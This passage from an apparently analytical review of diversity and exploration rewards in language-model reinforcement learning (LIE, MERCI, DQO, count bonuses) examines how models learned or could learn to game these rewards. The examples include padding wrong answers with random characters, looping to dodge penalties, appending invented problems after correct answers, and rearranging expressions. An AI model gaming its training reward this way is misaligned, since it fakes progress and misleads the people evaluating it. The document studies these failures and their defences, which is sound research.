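*Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained a model for medical reasoning, encountered the same padding and penalised responses in which too few of the 3-grams were distinct. It claims the penalty ensures that longer responses add "novel and meaningful content", but the penalty can only ensure that enough of the 3-grams are distinct, so a response made of random words would pass.

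A length reward doesn't always lead to repetition, however. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics without known answers, using a reward for format and length, and tracked the longest passage that each response repeated. Repetition was high at first, mostly because the model repeated the LaTeX command that boxes the final answer, but it fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. This measure would detect a loop but not text that rambles without repeating itself. Whether a length reward leads to padding probably depends on the form of the reward and on what other requirements the model has to meet.

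The threshold for repetition matters less than one might expect. The next table shows the 4-billion model trained with the clip-higher variant of GRPO.

| Occurrences allowed before the penalty | In-domain average | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LIE | 49.9 | 22.2 | 54.1 |
| 6 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 24.5 | 54.1 |
| 15 | 51.5 | 22.4 | 56.0 |

All three thresholds beat the baseline on average, so the benefit does not depend on an exact value. A threshold of ten has the best average, but on OlympiadBench it is the worst of the three and no better than the baseline. With one run per setting, it is hard to say whether ten is better than six or fifteen.

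Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 6 penalizes some of the repetition that mathematics needs. One of their examples, the word "therefore", doesn't quite fit their definition of a state, because it counts as a repeat only if the nine tokens around it also recur. Restated formulas are a more plausible example. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a threshold of 15 is loose enough for the model to reach its target length with repetitive text.

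They also tried penalty weights (β) of 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy was nearly the same with both, but the higher weight gave shorter responses.

### Whether the two terms amount to maximising the count

Wang and colleagues say that maximising the two terms together is equivalent to maximising the count, because the length term raises the maximum possible C and the repetition term then brings C up to that maximum. If the equivalence were exact, the new reward would still be open to hacking, because it would have the same optimum as the reward that failed, and random characters can reach that optimum.

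The replacement is not equivalent to the count, as the cases below show. The figures are calculated from the published formulas and apply to wrong answers to a problem with a target of 1,500 tokens. "Reasoning" means relevant text in which no 10-gram recurs.

| Wrong answer | Length | Count C | Reward under LIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,200 | 1,191 | −0.01 |
| Reasoning | 1,500 | 1,491 | 0 |
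| Reasoning, then 300 random characters | 1,500 | 1,491 | 0 |
| Reasoning, then 6,992 random characters | 8,192 | 8,183 | 0 |
| A 50-token passage written 30 times | 1,500 | 50 | −0.6 |
| An 819-token passage written 10 times | 8,190 | 819 | 0 |

The response in the last row is nine-tenths repetition. It gets the same reward as a response of similar length with ten times as many distinct states, because each 10-gram occurs at most ten times and the penalty starts at eleven occurrences. Any loop avoids the penalty if each round is long enough that the response reaches the token limit within ten rounds.

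The penalty can also apply to a response that has almost the maximum count. If a 5,000-token solution contains the same ten-token formula eleven times and otherwise repeats nothing, it loses only ten of 4,991 possible distinct states but still receives the full 0.6 penalty.

Wang and colleagues also relate the penalty to the older bonus that shrinks as 1/√N with the number of visits N, but the resemblance is loose. The older bonus shrinks gradually, with a second visit earning 71% as much as the first and a tenth earning 32%. LIE applies no penalty to the first ten occurrences, then applies the full penalty at the eleventh.

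The abstract of the later version, *Learn to Explore In-Context via Reinforcement Learning*, more cautiously calls length a "simple and effective proxy" for the capacity to explore. This claim is easier to defend because a longer response has room for more ideas, whether or not it contains them.

### Nonsense still passes, but more of it earns nothing

The table shows that the recipe does not penalise nonsense itself. Once a wrong answer has reached its target length, neither penalty applies to text that avoids frequent repetition, including non-repeating noise.

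Adding noise can even help a response that is below the target. Suppose that all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong. Seven contain 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and the eighth adds 300 random characters. The seven earn −0.01 and the eighth earns 0. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a noisy response got under the direct reward for C, even though η is tiny.

There is weak evidence that repetition penalties can push a model towards gibberish in practice. In the log *Iteration 30 solve RL collapse*, ironbar, an individual engineer, noticed gibberish after starting to use a repetition penalty to stop overlong outputs. It is unclear from the log whether the penalty was part of the reward or a sampling setting, and a sampling setting could produce gibberish without the model having learned to produce it.

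Judging from the formulas, the most likely reason LIE stayed stable when the reward for C collapsed is that the new reward eventually stops increasing. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation. They credit the stability to using length as a stand-in for capacity and redundancy as a constraint.

Under the direct reward, a model that has written everything useful after 1,500 tokens can still gain by adding 6,000 tokens of noise, but under LIE this noise earns nothing. The model only has to write somewhat more than it used to, and a few hundred tokens is about the length of one more check or attempt. The starting model is far more likely to write another check than a string of random characters, so in most groups the responses that reach the target will be ordinary reasoning, and training will reinforce it. Once all eight wrong answers are long enough and free of excessive repetition,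 they earn 0 and the group has no further effect on training.

One published ablation, in which Wang and colleagues varied the additional length demanded (ΔL), comes close to removing this ceiling. Length and accuracy grew steadily with 100 or 500 extra tokens, but with 8,000 the model fell into repetition loops and its reasoning got worse. They attribute this to the sudden demand for lengths at which the model couldn't yet reason. But responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so the target was unreachable whenever the original response was longer than about 200 tokens. In those cases, lengthening a wrong answer could always reduce the deduction, right up to the limit, much as it could always earn more under the reward for C. This incentive could also explain the failure.

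The loops in that run are also a reason to doubt the repetition penalty. A 1,200-token wrong answer with a target of 9,000 loses 0.26 for being short. Looping until the token limit would avoid nearly all of that loss, but a deduction of 0.6 for the loop would outweigh the gain. If the penalty was active, the model should not have gained from any loop that the penalty caught. The appendix gives no explanation, but perhaps the repeated passages were long enough to occur no more than ten times, the program calculates the penalty differently from the formula, or the run left it out.

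The ceiling may also be less firm than the formula suggests. In the run with the length term alone, responses became extremely long, although the term gives no reward for exceeding the target. This may have happened because a model that starts repeating itself often fails to stop. Or the target may have moved. The formula takes the reference length from the model before training, but the paper describes ΔL as governing the "pace" of lengthening, which would make more sense if the program updated the reference as the model changed. A moving target would again reward longer responses, a few hundred tokens at a time.

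The two rewards also differ in several ways at once. LIE has a ceiling, exempts correct answers from the length term and scores every wrong answer below every right one. The direct reward, judging by its description, had none of these features. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that rewarded C only up to a target and only on wrong answers, which would show whether the problem was the count itself or the lack of a limit on it.

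## Counting visits across the whole of training

Wang and colleagues counted states within a single response, whereas the older 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states counts visits over the whole of training. A mathematical guarantee supports this kind of bonus in small problems, but it depends on the program eventually running out of new states, which doesn't happen when the program writes text.

### The guarantee in small problems

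The guarantee comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem. A gambler faces m slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best one while losing as little as possible along the way. Under the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, the gambler plays on turn t whichever machine has the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 log t / n)

where n is the number of times the gambler has played that machine. The error in an average of n noisy results shrinks as 1/√n, so the second term is roughly how much better the machine might be than it has looked so far. Suppose there are two machines with payouts between 0 and 1, and by turn 1,000 the gambler has played one of them 10 times and the other 989 times. The bonuses are 1.18 and 0.12, so the rule picks the neglected machine even if it has never paid anything and the other has always paid in full.

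With m machines, the gambler's total loss after T turns, compared with always playing the best machine, is at most on the order of √(m T log T). For ten machines, this bound averages about 0.1 per turn over 10,000 turns and 0.01 over a million, up to a constant factor.

The proof assumes that the gambler can try every machine at least once. The bonus is useful only because another turn on the same machine gives new information about its average. Neither condition holds when a language model solves mathematics problems. There are far too many possible responses to try them all, and a rule that marks an answer wrong once will mark it wrong every time.

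Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, examined whether learning is easier when many different responses end in the same few answers. They treated each possible line of reasoning as a slot machine and proved that, in the worst case, the loss still grows with the number of lines of reasoning, however few answers there are. They recovered the usual guarantee by assuming that a learner that has seen one line of reasoning lead to an answer can recognise all the others that lead to it. They call this assumption idealised, and also prove a weaker bound for a learner that recognises only some of them.

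### The bonus for a string nobody has written before

The bonus for visiting a state falls to a tenth of its initial value by the 100th visit and a hundredth by the 10,000th. If there are only 100 states, the average bonus over a million visits is at most 0.02, so the main reward soon dominates.

Each new random string, however, earns the full bonus. Suppose a training run had 600 batches of 1,024 responses, about the size of the run in which Wang and colleagues rewarded distinct states directly, and every response consisted of 8,192 random digits. The model would write about 5 billion 10-grams, half the number of possible ten-digit strings. At the end of the run, a random 10-gram would still earn 87% of the full bonus on average. With 100 different tokens instead of ten digits, the bonus would hardly decline.

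Counting visits over the whole of training can even make noise relatively more attractive, because standard phrases that appear in thousands of correct solutions would soon add almost nothing to the reward.

### The noisy TV

Researchers encountered a similar problem with game-playing programs, or *agents*. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a bonus for surprise. A network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent received a larger bonus when the prediction was wrong. This often worked well, because new places are harder to predict than familiar ones. But a television showing random pictures stays hard to predict however long the agent watches.

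The researchers put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), which reports a similar finding, describes how the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. Burda and colleagues found that the television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal. In this case researchers observed the reward hacking directly.

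This bonus rewarded prediction error. A count-based bonus instead rewards visits to rarely seen states, so it would soon stop rewarding a television with ten channels, because the agent would have seen each channel many times. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an approach, apparently based on visit counts, that reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. It also says that counting is not feasible in many environments with many unique states. An exact count would still reward a television that never repeats an image, and random text is closer to that case.

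Later attempts to fix this had mixed results. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a method, known as RND, that predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network instead of the next image. The correct prediction then depends only on what the agent is looking at now, not on chance. But an image the predictor has never seen can still produce a large error. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND with a television that showed fresh white noise each time, and watching it still earned the highest bonuses.

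*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with an agent trained to reach a goal, in a grid where one room contained random noise. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as the other agent, even after finding the goal. It visited 91% of the states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but many of those states differed only in the noise. Adding the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by 8%. High state coverage was therefore a poor sign of useful exploration, as it was for the language model that wrote random characters.

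### Entropy bonuses

The simplest novelty bonus rewards *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The bonus therefore rewards the model for staying uncertain, whether or not the alternatives make sense. Because it involves no counting, it doesn't shrink with repetition as a count-based bonus does.

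Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such a bonus. If A(a) is the advantage of choosing token a and β is the weight of the bonus, the probability of each token is proportional to

exp(A(a) / β)

The formula implies that, when the vocabulary is large, a modest increase in the weight β can sharply reduce how often the model chooses the best token. Take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens in which one token has an advantage of 1 and all the others have 0. With β = 0.05, the model chooses the good token 99.97% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so only 13% of the time, because the small probabilities of the other tokens add up. Smaller weights can cause the same problem where the choice of token matters less. With an advantage of 0.01, a weight of 0.001 also gives 13%.

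This calculation describes an ideal solution that a short training run may never approach. Zhang and colleagues criticise entropy bonuses for encouraging variation one token at a time rather than coherent new lines of reasoning, but they don't report a run in which entropy grew out of control. Their work supports a theoretical concern about this bonus, not an observed case of hacking.

### Estimating visits with coin flips

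Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, tries to count similar passages as repeat visits. A second copy of the language model reads each response, and the copy's internal representation at each token serves as the state. If two passages differ by a few characters but have similar representations, the second should count as a partial repeat.

The program estimates how often each state has come up without keeping a table of visits. Each time a state comes up, the program flips 20 simulated coins, records each result as +1 or −1, and trains the second copy, with a small added network, to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its past results for that state. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, positive and negative results partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/n. The mean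 of the 20 squared predictions therefore estimates 1/n, and its square root gives the usual 1/√n.

Novelty measured this way includes things nobody wants to encourage. Before reinforcement learning, high scores went to new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms, but also to Python code and its supposed output, although the model had no means of running code. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the bonus in three steps:

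1. They keep only the highest-scoring tokens in each response, the top 30% in mathematics.
2. They discard isolated tokens and keep runs of neighbouring ones.
3. They remove the bonus from irrelevant content, such as code blocks, meaningless repetition and "rare characters generated solely to chase the bonus".

They also average the scores, so a response doesn't score higher merely because it is longer, and they cap the bonus at half the absolute value of the response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, each wrong one starts with an advantage of −0.58, which the bonus can raise to at most −0.29. Without the cap, the most novel response in the group could gain up to about 1.06 at the bonus's maximum weight in the GRPO runs, enough to make a wrong answer's advantage positive.

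By the same formula, the bonus disappears when all eight responses are wrong, because half of zero is zero. This prevents a tiny diversity reward from controlling the whole update. It also means that the bonus does not directly encourage exploration on problems the model never solves, where it would seem most useful.

The main mathematics tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with a GRPO variant called DAPO. Average Pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark, rose from 65.8% to 67.4% with GRPO and from 66.9% to 69.0% with DAPO.

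On database queries, MERCI's bonus recovered little of the lost variety. Pass@16 on the Spider test set fell from 94.6% for the original Llama model to 82.9% after GRPO. With MERCI added, it was 85.6%, a recovery of less than a quarter of the drop.

Without the third filter, MERCI did worse than plain GRPO in mathematics, averaging 38.9% accuracy and 63.8% Pass@k. The model could have learned to collect the bonus with irrelevant text, but Zhang and colleagues show no such text. They also describe training without the filter as potentially unstable, which could explain the drop instead, so the experiment is at most circumstantial evidence of hacking. The filter also covers only tricks that someone thought of in advance, so it may miss others.

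### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues count final answers and do not judge the reasoning. For each question, the program records how often the model has given each answer during training, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The bonus for an answer given N times is 1/√N, multiplied by 0.1 for Llama models or 0.2 for Qwen. The program divides the advantage by the standard deviation before adding the bonus, so the bonus stays small even when all the rewards in a group are equal.

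Counting different answers is manageable because the original models gave fewer than 50 per question on average, even after many samples. A model can't raise this count by padding its reasoning with symbols or rephrasing a solution.

The model could still write a new number at the end of each response. Song and colleagues guard against this "bonus hacking" by excluding the tokens of the final answer from the update, so training reinforces only the reasoning before them. They don't report any hacking, so this was a precaution. It is incomplete in principle, because training can still reinforce bad reasoning that leads to a new wrong answer.

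The plain bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers harm generalisation. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earned a positive bonus on its first three appearances, nothing on the fourth and a penalty after that. On the easier training set they used a constant of 1, so a new answer earned nothing and a repeated one incurred a penalty.

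Another version, Batch, ignores the history and penalises answers that occur more than once in the current group. A positive bonus for unique answers gave no meaningful improvement. Penalising repetition therefore worked better than rewarding novelty, and it has the advantage that a model can gain nothing from it beyond avoiding the penalty.

The table shows test results at the end of training, as percentages averaged over three runs. The Llama model was trained on the easier questions and the Qwen model on the harder ones.

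| Method | Llama 8B, Pass@1 | Llama 8B, Pass@32 | Qwen 7B, Pass@1 | Qwen 7B, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 23.8 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

The gains for Llama are larger, partly because ordinary GRPO got worse late in training. For Qwen, the 1.4-point gain in Pass@32 under Batch is about as large as the variation between runs.

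Final answers are harder to fake than n-grams, but counting them doesn't measure how many methods a model can use. An algebraic solution and a geometric one count as one answer if they reach the same result. These problems normally have one correct answer, so any other answer is wrong. Under Batch, the number of different answers in a group of eight rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. The bonus can help a model search for a correct answer it hasn't found, but it can't reward finding a second method that gives the same answer.

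### Counting distinct expressions

In some puzzles, the answer itself shows how the model solved the problem. In Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and different expressions can be correct. In the Stanford student project *Diversity-Aware RLOO for Pass@k Reasoning in Countdown*, Yang and Hansen rewarded a small Qwen model for finding several correct expressions. Unlike the older bonus, theirs counts only within the current group of eight responses.

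A program first converts each correct expression to a standard form by sorting the terms of sums and products, so that 44 + 19 + 35 and 35 + 44 + 19 count as the same. A correct response then earns

1 + λ / (number of correct responses in the group with the same form)

and a wrong one earns 0. Eight copies of one solution share a single bonus of λ, so duplicates add nothing to the total. This is a *correctness gate*, because only correct responses can earn the diversity reward, and random characters earn nothing.

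| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Correct responses out of 16 | Different forms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 55.0% | 72.0% | 8.80 | 1.54 |
| λ = 0.5 | 46.9% | 78.0% | 7.50 | 1.98 |
| λ = 1 | 32.8% | 68.0% | 5.24 | 1.76 |

The gain in Pass@16 at λ = 0.5 is three more puzzles solved out of the 50 in the test set. With one training run per setting, this is weak evidence of an improvement.

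Comparison within the group may explain why accuracy falls even though wrong answers earn nothing. Suppose all eight responses are correct, seven have the same form, and λ = 1. The seven earn 1.14 each and the eighth earns 2. The training algorithm compares each response with the average of the other seven, so the common solution gets an advantage of −0.12, and training makes it less likely because it is common, even though it is correct.

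The standard form also misses some duplicates. For the target 73 with the numbers 45, 20 and 98, the model trained without the bonus was right all 16 times and used one form. The model trained with λ = 0.5 was right 11 times and used four forms, including (20 − 45) + 98, 98 − (45 − 20) and (98 + 20) − 45. These three are the same calculation with the brackets moved, but the program rewards each as a different solution.

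Yang and Hansen present this as a limitation of their measure and mention reward hacking only as a general risk. But this case fits the definition on a small scale, since the model earned more of the diversity reward by rearranging an expression. We don't know how much of the rise from 1.54 to 1.98 forms came from such rearrangements. The correctness gate kept out nonsense but did not distinguish new solutions from old ones written differently.

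## Rewarding distance between embeddings

Yang and Hansen's program compared symbols, so it rewarded rearranged versions of one calculation as different solutions. Embeddings should do better, since a good embedding barely changes when only the wording or notation changes. Chen and colleagues, who trained a model to recommend a city, published Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) at the ICLR conference in 2026. DQO rewards a model for responses whose embeddings point in different directions. When the researchers combined this reward with a check of the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text.

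### The determinant score

For each prompt, the model writes a group of k responses, usually four. A smaller, separate model turns each response into an embedding of length 1. The program then fills in a matrix L with k rows and k columns, where each entry is the *cosine similarity* of two responses. This is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity score is

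D = ln det(L + I)

where det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each entry on the diagonal. For two responses with similarity s, this works out as

D = ln(4 − s²)

Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 therefore score ln 3.19 = 1.16, and two with a similarity of 0.1 score ln 3.99 = 1.38.

The determinant of L alone is the squared volume of a slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. If two edges are nearly parallel, the box is nearly flat and its volume is close to zero. Chen and colleagues added I because the logarithm of a volume near zero is a huge negative number, which made training unstable. Adding I also makes the score much less sensitive. Without it, the gap between the two pairs above would be 1.65 instead of 0.22.

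Training maximises the sum of the quality rewards plus α times D, minus a KL penalty. Each response's credit is the amount D would fall without it. In a group of four, this credit ranges from 0.22, when all four are identical, to 0.69, for a response whose embedding is at right angles to the other three. With α = 1, variety can therefore add at most 0.47 to a response's reward.

### The trouble with average distance

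A simpler score would be the average distance between pairs of responses. Chen and colleagues rejected this score because a model can raise it by producing a few tight clusters that lie far apart. The table compares the two scores for four responses, with distance calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Four responses | Average distance | Determinant score D |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1.61 |
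| Two identical pairs, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Two identical pairs, at right angles | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| All four at right angles to one another | 1 | 2.77 |

Two pairs of responses with opposite embeddings have a higher average distance than four unrelated responses. Their determinant is no higher than that of four copies of one response, because opposite vectors lie on the same line and enclose no volume. This is an extreme case, since embeddings of real texts rarely point in opposite directions.

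The city test compared the diversity scores as training rewards, with 100 answers from each model. The model trained with GRPO on quality alone answered Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average distance as the diversity reward, the model named New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest or Barcelona the other 15 times. With the determinant, it named eleven cities, but 86 of its answers were Budapest, Chiang Mai or New Orleans.

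Two cities, New Orleans and Asheville, came to dominate, as expected from the clustering argument. But both are in the southern United States, so they do not seem widely separated, and Chen and colleagues do not report how far apart the embeddings were. The determinant's advantage is also smaller than it looks from the number of cities. Two answers drawn at random name different cities 71% of the time with the determinant, 63% with average distance and 6% with GRPO. Chen and colleagues report only one model per method, so the test illustrates the argument but does not prove it.

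### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

The reward hacking appeared on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the quality reward checked only the final answer. Chen and colleagues report that the model learned to earn this reward with a correct answer and then write random or irrelevant content to raise its diversity score.

They print one example. The problem is to find how many coins Gretchen has in total, given that she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver ones. The model correctly calculates that she has 40 silver coins and 110 in all. It then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a long sum of powers of 5, and starts to solve that too.

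A simplified calculation shows why this raises the score. Suppose that the embedding of a text is the average of the embeddings of its parts, rescaled to length 1, which is roughly how many embedding models work. Two identical solutions have a similarity of 1 and score 1.10. If each is followed by a different unrelated text of the same length as the solution, and the embeddings of the solution and the two additions are all at right angles to one another, the similarity falls to 0.5 and the score rises to 1.32. If the additions are three times as long as the solution, the similarity is 0.1 and the score is 1.38, although both responses still solve the problem in the same way. GSM8K responses in the study could have up to 256 tokens, which left room for an addition of that length after a 64-token solution.

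The reward also favors correct answers. With α = 1 and groups of four, a correct response earns at least 1.22 and a wrong one at most 0.69, so giving up a correct answer for variety always lowers a response's reward. Once all four answers are correct, however, the diversity reward alone determines the update. Chen and colleagues don't give α for the run that went wrong, but the form of the hack is consistent with this calculation.

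This makes the hack harder to notice than the one in the study by Wang and colleagues, where accuracy dropped as the random characters appeared. A model that adds irrelevant text after the answer can keep its accuracy, so somebody has to check the length of the responses or read them.

A KL penalty may offer less protection against a fluent exam question than against random characters. The original model is much more likely to write the question, since one exercise often follows another in mathematical text. DQO's objective includes a KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues do not list its weight.

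Some of the irrelevant text may also come from the original model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a model of this kind may run on into a new exercise without any reward for doing so. They don't report how often this happened before training, or in a run that rewarded correct answers without the diversity term. They also don't report what share of responses contained irrelevant text after training. The diversity reward clearly gives the model an incentive to add such text, but without these comparisons we can't tell how much of the behaviour it caused.

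### A similar reward with no reported hacking

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) also added an embedding-based reward to a check of the final answer, and they do not report this problem. They made each response's embedding from the language model's own internal states, averaged over all the response's tokens. Their bonus b lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the other responses in the group do not cover the direction of that embedding.

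If the two methods use the same embeddings and add the same identity matrix, the credit that DQO gives a response equals −ln(1 − b), which increases with b. Both bonuses therefore rank the responses in a group in the same order, and irrelevant text that raises one will raise the other.

Training with this bonus worked well. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, the resulting 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate with 80 attempts matched that of a model trained with plain GRPO with 256 attempts. The outcome may have differed because Tuyls and colleagues started from an "Instruct" model, which had already learned to answer a question and stop, so it may rarely have produced irrelevant additions for training to reinforce.

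Some irrelevant text may also have gone unnoticed. Tuyls and colleagues found that the trained model's responses were less probable under the original model, and they interpret this as novelty. Irrelevant text could also make the responses less probable.

They did suspect the weakness in a separate experiment without training, in which they used the bonus to pick a varied subset from a large pool of responses. This method found correct answers with fewer checks in four of the five sampling settings they tried. The exception was a high temperature, which makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. They suspect that the resulting responses looked novel because they were less coherent, and that they were no more likely to contain a correct answer.

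### Multiplying by similarity to the prompt

Chen and colleagues first tried to repair DQO by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and each response, so that only responses related to the question would earn the diversity reward.

The model got around this by adding irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. In the printed example, the problem is to find how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks over five days at the office. The model correctly answers 5, then makes up another problem, about how many minutes Bobby walks his dog if the dog eats seven meals, and gives 14 as the answer. The invented problem is muddled, and the model ignores one of its conditions when solving it. But like the original, it is about Bobby and involves minutes and simple multiplication, so its embedding is presumably close to that of the prompt.

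The next table shows how such text can score higher than both an honest solution and a completely unrelated addition. The similarities are invented, and the score is for a group of two.

| Both responses contain | Similarity to each other | Score D | Similarity to the prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The solution and unrelated text | 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
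| The solution and a new problem about the same person | 0.6 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Multiplying by similarity to the prompt removes the reward for unrelated text. But this similarity measures whether a text is on the same topic, and a text can be about Bobby's minutes without helping to answer the question.

The Bobby example also depends on how the program finds the final answer. The response puts the same marker before the 5 and the 14. A program that read the last marked number would find 14 and mark the response wrong, so the trick seems to work only if the program reads the first. Chen and colleagues do not describe this part of their checker. Requiring the answer to come last would block the example as printed, but a model could still put irrelevant text before the answer or repeat the answer at the end. Embedding only the text up to the answer would also leave room for irrelevant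 text before it.

### Scoring the whole response

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the check of the final answer with a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to rate the quality of a complete response. They used it even for mathematics, where a simple rule could have checked the answer. They report that the hacking does not occur with this reward.

The answer check ignores everything after the answer, so extra text there could increase the diversity reward without lowering the reward for correctness. A reward model also scores the extra text, and should rate a response lower if it drifts into a question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues divide these ratings by the largest value observed, so that quality and diversity are on similar scales. Extra text then raises the total reward only if it adds more for diversity (at most 0.47 with their default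 settings) than it loses for quality.

The defence therefore depends on the weights, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests. When they added only a tenth of the identity matrix to L, the gap in score between a pair with similarity 0.9 and a pair with similarity 0.1 became about five times as large. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct 4-grams rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality rating fell from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, the same change with α = 2 lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. Chen and colleagues say the objective prioritised diversity, but they show no responses from these runs, so we don't know whether the model was writing irrelevant text or just worse answers.

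### Quality and diversity in the main experiments

The main experiments used α = 1 and groups of four. Those on mathematics used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO. Those on summarising news, writing short stories and following instructions used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with PPO, an older algorithm. The table covers mathematics (GSM8K) and instructions (Dolly). Diversity is measured over ten responses per prompt, and higher is better in every column. For Dolly, Pass@1 is the average rating from the reward model and Pass@10 is the best rating among ten responses. For GSM8K, both figures appear to be percentages of problems solved.

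| Task and method | Distinct 4-grams | 1 − BLEU overlap | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, quality reward only | 0.64 | 0.41 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, with an entropy bonus | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, quality reward only | 0.32 | 0.09 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, with an entropy bonus | 0.38 | 0.12 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
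| GSM8K, DQO with α = 5 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 77.7 | 93.3 |

DQO made the responses more varied on both tasks with little or no loss of average quality, and the best of ten responses improved. The entropy bonus did slightly better on the quality of GSM8K answers but much worse on Dolly. A fourth method, which rewards improbable correct answers, raised the share of distinct 4-grams on GSM8K to 0.86, but its Pass@10 fell to 80.4%.

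Small differences in Pass@1 on Dolly mean little. Chen and colleagues report 5.92 for DQO in one table and 6.56 in another, with the same settings, and do not explain the discrepancy. The gap is more than twice DQO's lead over training on quality alone.

None of these diversity measures was part of the training reward, which is a clear strength of the results. But distinct 4-grams and BLEU overlap only compare wording, so Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate diversity from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, it gave the model trained on quality alone 0.2 and the DQO model 0.5, but its explanation relies heavily on repeated or varied phrases, such as openings that announce a step. Lee and colleagues counted solution strategies instead and found that DQO produced slightly more than GRPO at one model size and fewer at another.

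In a small human study, participants compared responses to 18 prompts and on average judged DQO's more diverse for 17 of them, with one tie. Chen and colleagues say that the human scores are highly correlated with GPT-4o-mini's, but the correlation calculated from their printed scores is only about 0.41. Both sets of scores favoured DQO overall, but they often differed on which prompts showed its largest advantage.

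### The weaknesses of a reward model

A reward model can also score the text after the answer, but it is easier to exploit than a rule that compares the final number with the known solution. Such a rule never accepts 14 when the solution is 5. A reward model only estimates quality, so training now maximises two proxies, one for quality and one for variety.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores from leading reward models depend more on whether reasoning is coherent than on whether it is correct. Disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed the scores significantly, which helps explain why a reward model would penalise an abrupt change of subject. But removing the problem statement hardly changed them. A coherent solution might therefore score well even if it solves the wrong problem or reaches a wrong answer. The reward model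 used for DQO is newer than the study and may be better in this respect.

Training can also exploit such errors. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes models that get high scores from a reward model while producing low-quality text. According to its theoretical analysis, the main cause is that reward models cannot reliably tell excellent responses from merely great ones. This matters more as training progresses, because more responses become good enough to fall in that range.

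The GSM8K results are somewhat reassuring because accuracy barely changed and the answers can be checked independently. The Dolly results are less reassuring because the same reward model guided training and rated the responses afterwards, so a DQO model that had learned to exploit it would have received higher ratings.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reward model limits DQO on reasoning tasks, where most training relies on checking the answer. A combined reward, with a rule checking the answer and a reward model rating the whole response, might keep the advantages of both, but they don't report trying one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives the diversity reward only for correct answers. That would not have prevented this hack, because the irrelevant text came after answers that were already correct.

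## Rewarding different wording and different equations

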